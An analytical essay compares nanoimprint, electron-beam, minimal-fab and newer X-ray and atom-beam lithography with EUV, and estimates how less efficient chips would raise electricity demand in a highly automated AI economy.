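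DNP has begun evaluating the template and aims for mass production in 2027. It is targeting imprint-related sales of 4 billion yen, or about $25 million, in the 2030 financial year. That is less than a tenth of the price of one EUV machine, so DNP seems to expect a small market for now. It says the template could replace "a portion" of the EUV steps. Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps* suggests these could be contact layers and other steps with looser tolerances, and notes that no foundry has committed to imprinting for mass production.

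### Chinese imprinting machines

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to put up with imprinting's faults, because they can't buy EUV machines. In August 2025 Prinano, the best-known Chinese developer, delivered a machine to a Chinese maker of specialized chips, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025). The machine imprints field by field, as Canon's does. Prinano says it can handle line widths below 10 nm, compared with 14 nm for Canon's.

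To make processors, a machine must align patterns accurately as well as print narrow lines. Prinano's other model, the PL-AS, also prints lines below 10 nm, but TrendForce gives its alignment only as "sub-100nm". The PL-AS presses the whole wafer at once, which is faster than working field by field but makes local distortions much harder to correct. An error of even 50 nm would put a contact several transistor features away from its target. TrendForce reports that Prinano does not intend to compete in advanced processors or AI chips.

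The PL-AS suits photonic chips, which guide light and need few aligned layers. In June 2026 a Shenzhen company received one to use instead of an imported DUV machine. Prinano claims that this cuts production costs to about a tenth. The South China Morning Post notes continuing debate over the method's volumes, its yields and its value for other kinds of chips. 虎嗅网 says most of the suitable products have fewer than ten aligned layers. Advanced processors have several times as many layers. 虎嗅网 also says manufacturers still can't predict how long a template will last.

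Canon's own machine might also reach China. Its overlay and resolution bring it under American export controls, but Koch and Patel argue that Japan's rules don't prohibit a buyer from re-exporting it. They think SMIC or a company linked to Huawei might try it even if yields are poor, because they lack better options.

### What the 90% energy saving covers

Articles about nanoimprint often mention a 90% reduction in power use. The figure comes from a Japanese environmental award that DNP, Canon and Kioxia received in 2022. DNP (2022) describes the achievement as cutting the power for the "pattern transfer process" to about 10% of what conventional methods use. The figure covers only the lithography step, not the rest of the manufacturing process or the electricity a chip uses once it is running.

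Koch and Patel apply the claim to the machines themselves, which gives a power draw of about 100 kilowatts for Canon's machine and over 1,000 for an EUV machine. Canon's machine is slower, so the percentage of energy saved per wafer would be smaller than the difference in power suggests. At the advertised speeds, each wafer would take 1 kilowatt-hour per pass by imprinting and at least 4.5 by EUV, a reduction of nearly 80%.

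Even the full saving is tiny compared with what AI chips consume. Tom's Hardware puts an EUV machine at 1,400 kilowatts. At 75 wafers an hour and 20 passes per wafer, EUV lithography takes about 370 kilowatt-hours for each 3 nm wafer. If all 60 dies on the wafer worked, they would make 30 Rubin processors, which would use about 3 million kilowatt-hours in five years at full power. Cutting the lithography energy by 90% would save about 0.01% of that. The world's 250 to 300 EUV machines would together draw at most about 0.4 gigawatts, while the industry expects to add 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI systems in 2026.

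If imprinting matched a 5 nm EUV process, the finished chips would have an efficiency penalty k of 1, but rough edges could raise it. Bits&Chips' *Nanoimprint lithography won’t compete with EUV anytime soon* explains that roughness in the template carries over to the wafer, where it can cause short circuits, leakage or slower circuits. Leakage rises steeply as a transistor's gate gets shorter, so the shortest parts of an uneven gate can add more leakage than the longer parts save.

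Poor overlay could also force designers to leave more room between features, which lengthens the wires. Micron's proposed layout changes are a mild example, affecting only a few places. If defects or misalignment forced a manufacturer back from 5 nm to 7 nm dimensions, the logic would use about 1.4 times as much energy. Low yield alone would make each working chip more expensive but no less efficient.

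Imprinting would therefore reach the electricity limit no sooner than EUV would for the same amount of computing. For now, the small number of machines limits it. Canon told the newspaper Nikkei in 2024 that it aimed to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years. At the advertised speeds, about eight four-cell clusters could do the work of the 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of Rubin systems a year. If imprinting could handle every layer, a year's sales at Canon's target would add enough patterning capacity for roughly 1 to 3 gigawatts of these systems a year.

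Using imprinting for only some layers is more realistic and could still let the same number of EUV machines support more computing. Dylan Patel estimates that 3 nm logic accounts for 1.1 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin systems. He expects EUV machines to support 200 gigawatts a year in 2030. If imprinting took over a quarter of the logic passes, that would rise to about 230 gigawatts. If it took over the memory passes as well, the total would reach around 410. Memory is also the use for which Canon's machine is closest to being good enough.

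## Writing chips without masks: electron-beam tools and very small factories

Canon's imprinting machine still needs a template, and an electron beam has to draw the master for each one. The same kind of beam can draw a circuit directly on the wafer. With this method, called maskless lithography, the pattern is a computer file, so an engineer can change a design and start writing the new version the same day. Laboratories have made experimental chips this way for decades. Factories seldom use the method because a beam draws one spot at a time, while an optical machine exposes many square millimetres at once.

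### How long one beam takes

The beam draws on a resist that changes chemically where electrons hit it. Each resist needs a certain dose, the electric charge that has to land on each square centimetre. Liu, Tran and colleagues, in *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, calculate the time for one layer as

writing time = (wafer area × share of it written × dose) / (current per beam × number of beams)

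A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 30 microcoulombs per cm², the tool has to deliver about 0.011 coulombs. A single 10-nanoampere beam would take about 12 days to write one layer, and an advanced processor has dozens of layers. Writing ten wafers an hour would require about 3,000 such beams, and matching an EUV machine that handles 75 wafers an hour would require about 22,000.

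A stronger beam would help, but electrons repel one another. Packing more of them into a beam makes it spread, which blurs the spot on the wafer. Designers therefore prefer many weak beams to a few strong ones.

Finer patterns need more charge per unit area. Electrons arrive at random, so if a small square receives N of them on average, the actual number typically varies by √N. At 30 microcoulombs per cm², a 45 nm square receives about 3,800 electrons, which varies by 1.6%. A 16 nm square receives only about 480, which varies by 4.6%. Liu and colleagues want to keep the variation below 3%, which requires a less sensitive resist that needs more electrons. The table shows the doses they recommend and the number of 10-nanoampere beams needed at each dose to write ten half-covered wafers an hour.

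| Size of square | Dose (microcoulombs per cm²) | Electrons per square | Beams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 20 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 32 nm | 40 | 2,600 | 3,900 |
| 20 nm | 80 | 2,000 | 7,900 |
| 16 nm | 100 | 1,600 | 9,800 |
| 11 nm | 300 | 2,300 | 29,500 |

The tool also has to switch every beam on and off at the right moments, which takes a lot of data. In gbbinbum's SemiWiki forum thread *Maskless lithography*, one contributor calculates the data rate for 20 nm squares. A wafer has nearly 180 trillion of them, so at 50 wafers an hour the tool would need 2.5 to 3 terabits per second, even at one bit per square. A single stack of high-bandwidth memory can supply data faster than that. Another contributor replied that the harder part is getting the data to thousands of switches next to the beams and keeping them in step with a moving wafer.

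### Using the beam only for cuts

Writing time is proportional to the area written, so an electron beam is more practical if it does only a small part of the work. Liu and colleagues recount that Yan Borodovsky of Intel proposed in 2010 to divide the work between optical lithography and a second method, and that David Lam of the toolmaker Multibeam proposed the same year to use electron beams as the second method. A DUV machine would print parallel lines, and a film on the sides of those lines would double their number, as in DNP's method for making templates. The electron beam would then cut the lines into separate wires. The cuts cover only about 3% of the area. Without the beam, a fab would need four DUV exposures or one EUV exposure to make the cuts.

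In 2012 Liu and colleagues described a design with 88 small electron-beam columns in a grid above the wafer, each writing its own area of about 26 by 33 mm. They calculated a throughput of 7.7 wafers an hour for 45 nm cuts and 2.5 for 16 nm cuts. By their formula, the same columns would need about four hours to write a half-covered wafer at the 16 nm dose.

A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month would need about 28 of these tools for each layer of 16 nm cuts, and would still need its DUV machines. But its transistors could be as small as DUV multi-patterning allows, so using the beam would not make the chips less efficient. Cutting therefore looks like the most plausible way to use electron beams for AI processors, if the tool can place each cut to within a few nanometres.

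### Mapper Lithography

Mapper, a spin-off from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, wanted to write whole layers. *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*, a 2013 paper by de Boer, Dansberg and colleagues, described a planned machine that would write ten wafers an hour with 13,260 beams. Together the beams would deliver 170 microamperes, or about 13 nanoamperes each.

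That total is almost six times the current in the example above, partly because Mapper's beams sweep the whole wafer, including the areas they leave blank. At the dose Mapper used in one test, 42 microcoulombs per cm², sweeping a wafer would take nearly three of the six minutes available, leaving the rest for loading, alignment and other overhead.

To prevent blurring, Mapper split each beam into 49 thinner ones. These passed through tiny holes in a chip, which could deflect any of them into a plate further down that blocked it. TSMC made these chips with a 65 nm process, and Mapper etched the holes. Optical fibres were to carry 3.5 gigabits per second for each of the 13,260 original beams, or 46 terabits per second in total. By comparison, *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000* describes a machine that writes masks for 5 nm chips with a data rate of 0.3 terabits per second. Mapper needed so much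 data because it controlled the beams in steps of only a few nanometres to place the edges of each feature accurately.

The company's smaller working version, the FLX-1200 at the French research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble, had 65,000 of the thin beams, a tenth of the full design. Stegemann (2018), in *MAPPER*, a company presentation, reported that the tool was close to covering a 300 mm wafer in an hour and had written lines with half-pitches of 60 and 40 nm. She put the output at over 450 wafers a month, compared with fewer than 25 for a single-beam tool. An EUV machine completes about 49,000 passes a month, so matching one would have taken about 110 of Mapper's tools, and they couldn't print such fine lines. Overlay was also poor, with errors of 15 to 25 nm in tests at Leti.

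Mapper planned to increase the number of beams to 1.6 million and then 5.2 million, but it ran out of cash. It went bankrupt on 28 December 2018, with about 270 employees. A few days earlier, its operating director had said that the technology now worked. Investors, lenders and the state had put in more than €400 million. According to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet* (2018), the Dutch government finally triggered the bankruptcy by calling in its loans.

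The market had also shrunk. Mapper's plan was attractive while chipmakers doubted that EUV would succeed. According to van Gerven's *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, ASML had concluded around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough. Once EUV began to work in factories, Mapper started promoting its tool for unique chips, such as security chips each wired with a different code. ASML's chief executive thought that market would need at most one tool a year. Stegemann also gives the example of a 28 nm chip that needs about 51 masks, of which Mapper's tool would replace one.

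ASML bought Mapper's patents a month after the bankruptcy and offered jobs to most of its technical staff (ASML, 2019). Van Gerven reports that the Pentagon wanted to keep Mapper's technology out of enemy hands and that the Dutch government had asked ASML to step in. The purchase therefore isn't evidence that ASML had changed its mind about the technology.

Mapper's bankruptcy doesn't prove that ten wafers an hour is impossible. A contributor to the SemiWiki thread estimates that the first production EUV machine cost $3 billion to $4 billion to develop, many times what Mapper had. But even if Mapper's tool had reached ten wafers an hour, it would have been less than a seventh as fast as an EUV machine that handles 75.

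### Multibeam

Multibeam, the California company where Liu and colleagues worked, now sells electron-beam tools to customers who need few wafers or unusual patterns. David Lam founded it in 2010, thirty years after he started Lam Research, a major supplier of chipmaking equipment.

SkyWater (2024), an American contract chipmaker, announced in July 2024 that its Minnesota factory had received Multibeam's first production system. The factory uses 200 mm wafers, and SkyWater called the system the only production machine that could print features below 50 nm on wafers of that size. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* gives the earlier tool's resolution as 80 nm. The two figures may refer to different kinds of pattern.

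The second-generation MBX-300, which Multibeam introduced in 2026, takes 300 mm wafers. LaPedus reports that a tool can have about 18 columns, each with a single beam. Multibeam's *Our Products* lists minimum feature sizes of 30 nm for isolated features and 50 nm for dense ones. The typical overlay error is up to 30% of the line width, or 15 nm for 50 nm lines. Each writing chamber typically processes one or two wafers an hour, and a system can have up to three chambers.

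This throughput probably applies to sparse patterns. In 2012 Liu and colleagues expected each column to deliver 15 nanoamperes at 5,000 volts, the voltage that the MBX uses. With a resist that needs 20 microcoulombs per cm², 18 such columns could write only about 7% of a wafer's area in an hour. Columns may deliver more current now, but they would need about seven times as much to write a pattern covering half of one wafer in an hour. Multibeam lists up to 25 wafers an hour for adding identity codes to chips, which requires very little writing.

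Multibeam's *MBX-300* lists the main uses as advanced packaging, photonics, quantum computing and compound semiconductors. MacWilliams, Ceballos and colleagues (2023) add prototypes and products made in many versions but small numbers. None of these is mass-produced AI logic, and LaPedus notes that the tool isn't really meant for leading-edge logic or memory.

Packaging is the market closest to AI. A large interposer doesn't fit in one exposure of an optical machine, so it needs several that line up precisely. The MBX can write a continuous pattern across the whole wafer and adjust the wiring when the dies in a package are slightly out of place. This could be quite useful if chiplets become larger and more numerous, but the dies would still come from an ordinary fab.

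Orders seem to be few so far. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for research and training, with delivery planned for 2027.

### Japan's Minimal Fab

An electron-beam tool simplifies only lithography. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) tried to simplify the whole factory by making everything in it smaller. Its Minimal Fab uses wafers half an inch (12.5 mm) across, each of which holds about one chip. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes machines that are each 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high. Sealed containers protect the wafers between machines, so the factory doesn't need a clean room.

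Shiro Hara, who invented the system, told Nanoindustry, a Russian trade journal, that a versatile production line has about 50 machines. They need electricity, nitrogen, compressed air and a way to remove waste gases. Liquid chemicals come in small containers because cleaning a wafer takes less than a millilitre. In a 2018 presentation, Hara put the cost of a line at ¥500 million, compared with ¥500 billion for a conventional factory. *Minimal Fab Solution*, from Yokogawa, which sells the system, gives a range of a few hundred million to several billion yen.

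The exposure machine replaces the mask with an array of tiny mirrors, like the one in a digital projector. Ultraviolet light shines on the array, and each mirror tilts to turn one spot of the image on or off. This exposes many spots at once, which avoids the slowness of a single electron beam, but the features are very large. Nanoindustry's report on a seminar about the system gives a limit of about 500 nm, with plans for 350 nm and for an electron-beam machine that would reach 100 nm. The transistors Hara showed in 2018 had gates 10,000 nm long.

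The best-documented product is a small circuit for Japan's space agency, JAXA. The agency's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) describes a working chip that includes a four-bit register. The chip has about 1,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. One of the agency's circuit engineers ran the machines himself. In 2021 Yokogawa reported another working circuit of about 1,000 transistors from its own laboratory.

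### How many small lines would equal a factory

Hara designed the system around one step per minute. A line that finishes a wafer every minute makes 43,200 a month, or about 500,000 a year. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 576 half-inch wafers, so an ordinary factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month processes as much wafer area as 28.8 million half-inch wafers. Matching that would take about 670 Minimal Fab lines, with more than 33,000 machines.

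At ¥500 million each, the 670 lines would cost about ¥330 billion, less than Hara's figure for the conventional factory. SemiMedia reports that a line needs about a hundredth of the floor area of a 300 mm fab, so together they would need nearly seven times as much space.

Actual performance has been much slower than one step per minute. At a trade show in 2013, AIST took seven wafers through 30 steps each. A wafer took 10 hours and 25 minutes on average, and processing took up 60% of that time, or 12.5 minutes per step. Finishing a prototype in less than 11 hours is very fast, since Hara says an ordinary line usually takes a month. But a line that finished one wafer every 12.5 minutes would make only about 3,500 a month. Matching the ordinary factory would then take more than 8,000 lines and cost over ¥4 trillion.

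AIST's current prices also suggest that the target is still far away. *クリエイティブミニマルファブ（CMF）2025年度単価表* (2025), the price list for its shared facility, gives a minimum price of ¥4,500 for one step with up to an hour of machine time. Thirty steps would cost at least ¥135,000, or about $840. If a user processed one wafer at a time, that would be nearly $700 per square centimetre, compared with $24 for a 5 nm wafer in Khan and Mann's cost model. Mass production should cost less, because a research facility charges for flexibility, but the difference is large.

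Small wafers also limit chip size. The resist is missing or uneven near the edge, which leaves a usable circle about 11 mm across. The largest square that fits is about 60 mm², a fourteenth the area of an H100's die. Chiplets could in principle get around this limit, but with 500 nm features each one would hold few transistors. Intel's processors of the mid-1990s, with features of about 600 nm, had roughly 3 million transistors on larger dies.

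People use very small factories for training and prototypes. Japan revived half-inch wafers in 2024 to teach chip engineers, according to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*. The American start-up InchFab also offers compact factories, and TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* mentions workforce training as a benefit. People willing to build their own tools can start even more cheaply. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) proposes an exposure machine that costs $3,000. These projects make it much easier to learn to make chips, but they do little to increase the world's supply of computing.

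### New companies with X-rays and atoms

Two newer companies want to simplify lithography and still print small features. Substrate, in San Francisco, uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. The company has printed features 12 nm wide, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, and TrendForce reports demonstrations at American national laboratories.

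The company's larger promises are still unproven. Its founder, James Proud, says the system can make 2 nm chips. *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Substrate also plans to run its own fabs and to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by 2030. Printing fine lines is only a small part of meeting these goals. X-rays are hard to focus because almost no material bends or reflects them, and a fab also needs accurate overlay, few defects and high throughput.

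TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* compares Substrate's approach to IBM's X-ray lithography of the early 1990s, although experts who spoke to TechInsights thought Substrate had something real. It is unclear whether the method is maskless. Substrate's description mentions no mask, but Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators* points out that writing patterns directly, without a mask, would be orders of magnitude too slow for mass production.

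Lace Lithography, in Norway, writes patterns with a beam of helium atoms. The atoms carry no charge, so they don't repel one another as electrons do, but this also makes them harder to steer. Cherney and Nellis of Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company had built prototype systems and that its beam was 0.1 nm wide, about the width of a hydrogen atom. That width isn't directly comparable to the 13.5 nm wavelength of ASML's light, which they compared it with, and the resist also limits how fine a pattern can be.

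Lace is at an earlier stage than Substrate. It raised €40 million to turn its experimental equipment into industrial systems (van Gerven, 2026, *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*). It wants a test tool in a pilot fab by 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *Norwegian start-up raises 40 million for helium atom beam lithography*) and plans commercial sales in the 2030s. Neither company can affect the supply of AI chips soon.

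### What doing without masks saves

A mask is a way of using slow electron-beam writing many times over, whereas a maskless factory repeats the writing for each wafer.

A maskless tool could save a designer a great deal of money on a short production run. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee and colleagues put a set of 16 nm masks at $5.7 million, which is $57,000 per wafer over a run of 100 wafers. Over 50,000 wafers, it is $114 per wafer, or about 3% of Khan and Mann's price for a 16 nm wafer. AI companies order thousands of identical wafers, so masks are a small part of their costs.

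Electron-beam machines may well be easier to copy than EUV machines. They need no tin plasma or Zeiss mirrors, and TSMC could make Mapper's switching chips with an old 65 nm process. But a slow machine has to be very cheap. LaPedus puts the price of a standard EUV machine at $180 million. If that machine processes 75 wafers an hour, a tool that writes ten wafers an hour would have to cost less than $24 million to compete on equipment cost, and a tool that writes one would have to cost less than $2.4 million. More machines also need more space and maintenance. Each wafer spends longer under the beam, so the beam has more time to drift out of alignment.

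### Energy use of the finished chips

Electron beams can write features fine enough for efficient chips. LaPedus mentions a single-beam tool from the German company Raith with a resolution below 5 nm. Writing such fine features quickly is difficult, and the faster tools have so far given up some resolution.

Mapper matched its 60 nm half-pitch to a 40 nm process and its 40 nm half-pitch to processes just below 28 nm. The MBX's 50 nm dense features fall between those two half-pitches. The estimates in *Moonwalk* and *Defying Moore* together imply that 28 nm logic uses about 7 times as much energy as 3 nm logic for the same computation. Scaling that ratio by feature width gives about 9 times for 40 nm logic.

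The same approach gives a rough estimate for Minimal Fab. Going from 90 nm at 1.2 volts to 500 nm at 3 volts raises switching energy about 35-fold. Going from 16 nm to 90 nm adds a factor of 8.8, and going from 3 nm to 16 nm adds a factor of 3.0. Multiplying the three gives about 900 times the energy of a 3 nm chip, and AIST's 10,000 nm transistors would use even more.

| Tool | Finest pattern | 300 mm wafers per hour, one layer | Logic energy relative to 3 nm |
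|---|---|---|---|
| Electron beam for cuts only (2012 design) | 16 nm | 2.5 | 1.4–2, if used for a 7 nm process |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | 40–60 nm half-pitch | About 1 | 7–9 |
| Multibeam MBX-300 | 50 nm, dense | 1–2 per chamber | 7–9 |
| Minimal Fab | 500 nm | 0.1, at its target speed | About 900 |

Minimal Fab's throughput is given for an equal area of small wafers. Substrate's 12 nm features would be small enough to avoid a penalty if the company could turn them into working transistors.

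A gigawatt of chips with an energy penalty of 7 to 9 would do as much computing as 110 to 140 megawatts of 3 nm chips, ignoring memory. An operator with enough spare electricity to add 20% to its computing with 3 nm chips could add 2 or 3% with the less efficient chips. With Minimal Fab's chips it could add about 0.02%, however many production lines it built.

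## An automated economy that expands on simpler chips: would electricity become the limit?

If machines did all the work, an economy could build chip factories much faster than today's companies can. Engineers, builders and technicians would no longer be scarce, so output could grow as fast as existing factories, mines and power stations could be used to build more. Such an economy might choose chips that are quicker to make but less energy-efficient, and it would then need extra electricity to run them.

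### How fast automated factories could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, divides this kind of growth into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robot factories build more robot factories without people. The last stage relies on nanotechnology. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, and the note tentatively estimates that the first automated doublings would take about a year each. Humanoid robots would start from a tiny base. Manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025, though that output was doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*

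Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found a similar rate with much more detailed data. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

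output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

For 398 industries this is a matrix equation, and solving it gives the fastest sustainable growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. As a simpler example, suppose an economy has one industry, which needs 75 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacement equipment. The remaining 45 cents goes into new capital, so the economy grows at 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year and doubles about every 14 months.

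The table shows how Binder's estimate changes as he adds more obstacles. In the "emergency" case, factories run around the clock except for maintenance and other unavoidable stops.

| Obstacles, added in turn | Growth per year, current hours | Growth per year, emergency | Doubling time, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost something | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
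| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and that technology otherwise stays as it is. He also assumes that the economy has already moved towards construction, machinery and metals, a shift he expects would take the United States several years. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder assumes full automation, which is the hardest step.

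### Whether chipmaking could keep up

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the same process for chips. Robots would mine the materials, then build and run the fabs, and the new chips would train better AI systems that could design better robots. Computing takes up a small share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Data centres make up 0.5% and electronics 6.4%, compared with 17% for machinery and almost 20% for construction.

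One commenter on Binder's essay thought cutting-edge chip production was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be tricky. The commenter still thought chips were unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth, but wanted to see the question analysed.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that he had studied how fast an economy could grow once its factories were suited to growth, which is a separate question from how fast it can grow from today's factories. He said that semiconductors are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that it could make up for long lead times by building more chip capacity. However, he had not investigated chips in detail, and he conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

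A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. By a rough calculation, an economy growing at 0.59 a year would be more than ten times larger after four years, so builders would have to start enough fabs today to supply an economy of that size. An economy could afford this if fabs were a small enough part of its spending. But far fewer fabs than that are under construction now, and extra money can't buy more EUV machines than ASML's suppliers can make parts for.

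A follow-up comment made much the same objection, saying it was unclear whether a huge increase in spending could compensate for the difficulty of expanding a very complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder is more cautious in the fourth part of his series, written later, than in his reply. He concedes there that chips, robots and vehicles need longer supply chains than metals or power, and could plausibly hold growth back more.

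Another comment suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that simpler chips at larger nodes might be "very doable". The commenter gave no figures, but the idea is reasonable for logic at 7 nm, where the energy penalty is modest. Memory production would still have to expand, which would require more EUV machines.

John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States, is much more sceptical about chipmaking in general. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, he estimates that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17 or 18% over the next two or three years. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five.

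Coleman's reasons mostly concern waiting times. ASML takes four or five months to assemble an EUV machine, and installing it in a fab brings the total to seven to nine months. A wafer can spend months going through a fab, and engineers need one or two years of test wafers to raise the yield of a leading-edge process. An AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next one, because nobody can simulate thousands of interacting steps well enough to skip the tests. Concrete also takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults appear only after equipment has run for weeks. He thinks humanoid robots would add little, because modern fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair.

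Coleman has relevant experience, but he says his growth estimate is ultimately a guess. It covers only two or three years, which is less time than it takes to build a leading-edge fab, so even a large effect might not show up in that period. The two main obstacles he names, EUV supply and the slow search for higher yields, are also much smaller for a process that engineers mastered years ago. He says a new kind of lithography that avoided EUV would change his mind. Returning to 7 nm or 12 nm would also avoid EUV, but the chips would use more electricity for the same computation.

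Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of skilled people to keep cumulative computing below 10³⁶ operations until 2034. Full automation would remove that shortage, but the world could not come close to powering even 10³⁶ operations at present efficiency. With the 8-bit efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin, they would take about 37 million terawatt-hours, or over a thousand years of the world's electricity consumption.

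### Watts per replaced worker

Binder's figures also make it possible to estimate how much electricity the computing in an automated economy would use. He assumes that a server with eight GPUs does 30 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic and draws 12 kilowatts, which is 400 watts per petaflop. For the human brain, he uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that one petaflop is plausibly enough to match its performance. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 petaflops. One server could replace about 130 workers, and each would need

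0.23 / 30 × 12,000 W = 92 W

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's rack for the same computation. At that ratio, the figure rises to about 210 watts. At a ratio of 10, it would rise to 920 watts.

The server's assumed speed is somewhat generous for H100s, on which Binder bases his costs. Eight H100s do only about 16 petaflops, not counting the multiplications by zero that they skip. Eight B200s do 36 petaflops, though, so 400 watts per petaflop is about right for the Blackwell generation at peak speed. Real programs rarely reach that peak, and running below it would raise all the figures in proportion.

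Physical jobs also require a robot body, which Binder says uses about 1 kilowatt. A robot can work around the clock, replacing about four people, but its computers then have to run continuously. At one petaflop, they would use 400 watts on leading-edge chips. Computing would match the body's 1 kilowatt at a penalty of only 2.5, and would use four times as much as the body at a penalty of 10. The earlier figure of 920 watts at a penalty of 10 is lower because it covers one person's work.

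The amount of computing each worker needs matters far more than the penalty. Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a factor of 10,000. The last column of the table gives the total for 3.5 billion workers, roughly the world's workforce, on leading-edge chips. For comparison, the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,400 gigawatts.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Per worker, leading-edge chips | Per worker, penalty of 2.3 | Per worker, penalty of 10 | 3.5 billion workers, leading-edge chips |
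|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.9 W | 2 W | 9 W | 3 GW |
| 10¹⁵ | 92 W | 210 W | 920 W | 320 GW |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.2 kW | 21 kW | 92 kW | 32,000 GW |

At the low end, even a terrible chip would do. At the high end, even the best chips would need more than nine times the world's present electricity. The penalty makes a real difference only in the middle of the range. If computing takes a share φ of all electricity, a penalty k multiplies total demand by

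1 + φ·(k − 1)

Adding the 320 gigawatts of computing in Carlsmith's central estimate to today's demand makes φ about 9%. A penalty of 2.3 would then raise total demand by 11%, and a penalty of 10 would raise it by nearly 80%. At the top of his range, φ is about 90%, and a penalty of 2.3 would more than double total demand.

Judging by today's language models, at least some office work seems to need less than a petaflop. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second does about 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate. If it used only a tenth of its chips' peak speed, it would draw about 80 watts while working. Long documents take more computation, and an AI system may run many copies of a model at once to do one person's job, so the total could be much higher.

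The penalty has little effect on costs in Binder's model. Electricity is 3.8% of a data centre's revenue, and a penalty of 2.3 would raise that to about 9%, but data centres make up only 0.5% of the economy's output. When Binder makes robots ten times as expensive and computing needs ten times as large, growth at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. In his reply to the commenters, he acknowledged that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected that to pass quickly as AI became more efficient.

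### 200 gigawatts of new chips a year

The same question could arise well before full automation. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the EUV machines of 2030 to allow at most about 200 gigawatts of new AI systems a year. If these ran continuously, one year's production would use

200 GW × 8,760 h ≈ 1,750 TWh

of electricity a year. Doing the same computing on chips with a penalty of 2.3 would take 460 gigawatts and about 4,030 terawatt-hours, roughly what the United States uses.

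| | Leading-edge chips | Penalty of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 200 GW | 460 GW |
| Electricity per year | 1,750 TWh | 4,030 TWh |
| Compared with all data centres in 2024 (415 TWh) | 4.2 times | 9.7 times |
| Share of the world's present electricity use | 6% | 13% |
| Compared with the growth of world electricity use in 2024 (about 1,100 TWh) | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |

Chips last for several years, so their total electricity use would build up. After five years of production at this rate, the leading-edge chips would use about 8,800 terawatt-hours a year and the less efficient ones about 20,000, two-thirds of the world's present electricity consumption. Cooling would add to these figures, and idle time would reduce them.

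Power would therefore be a serious constraint at 200 gigawatts a year even with the best chips, because the expansion would need more than the world's recent annual growth in electricity. With simpler, less efficient chips, it would need almost four times that growth.

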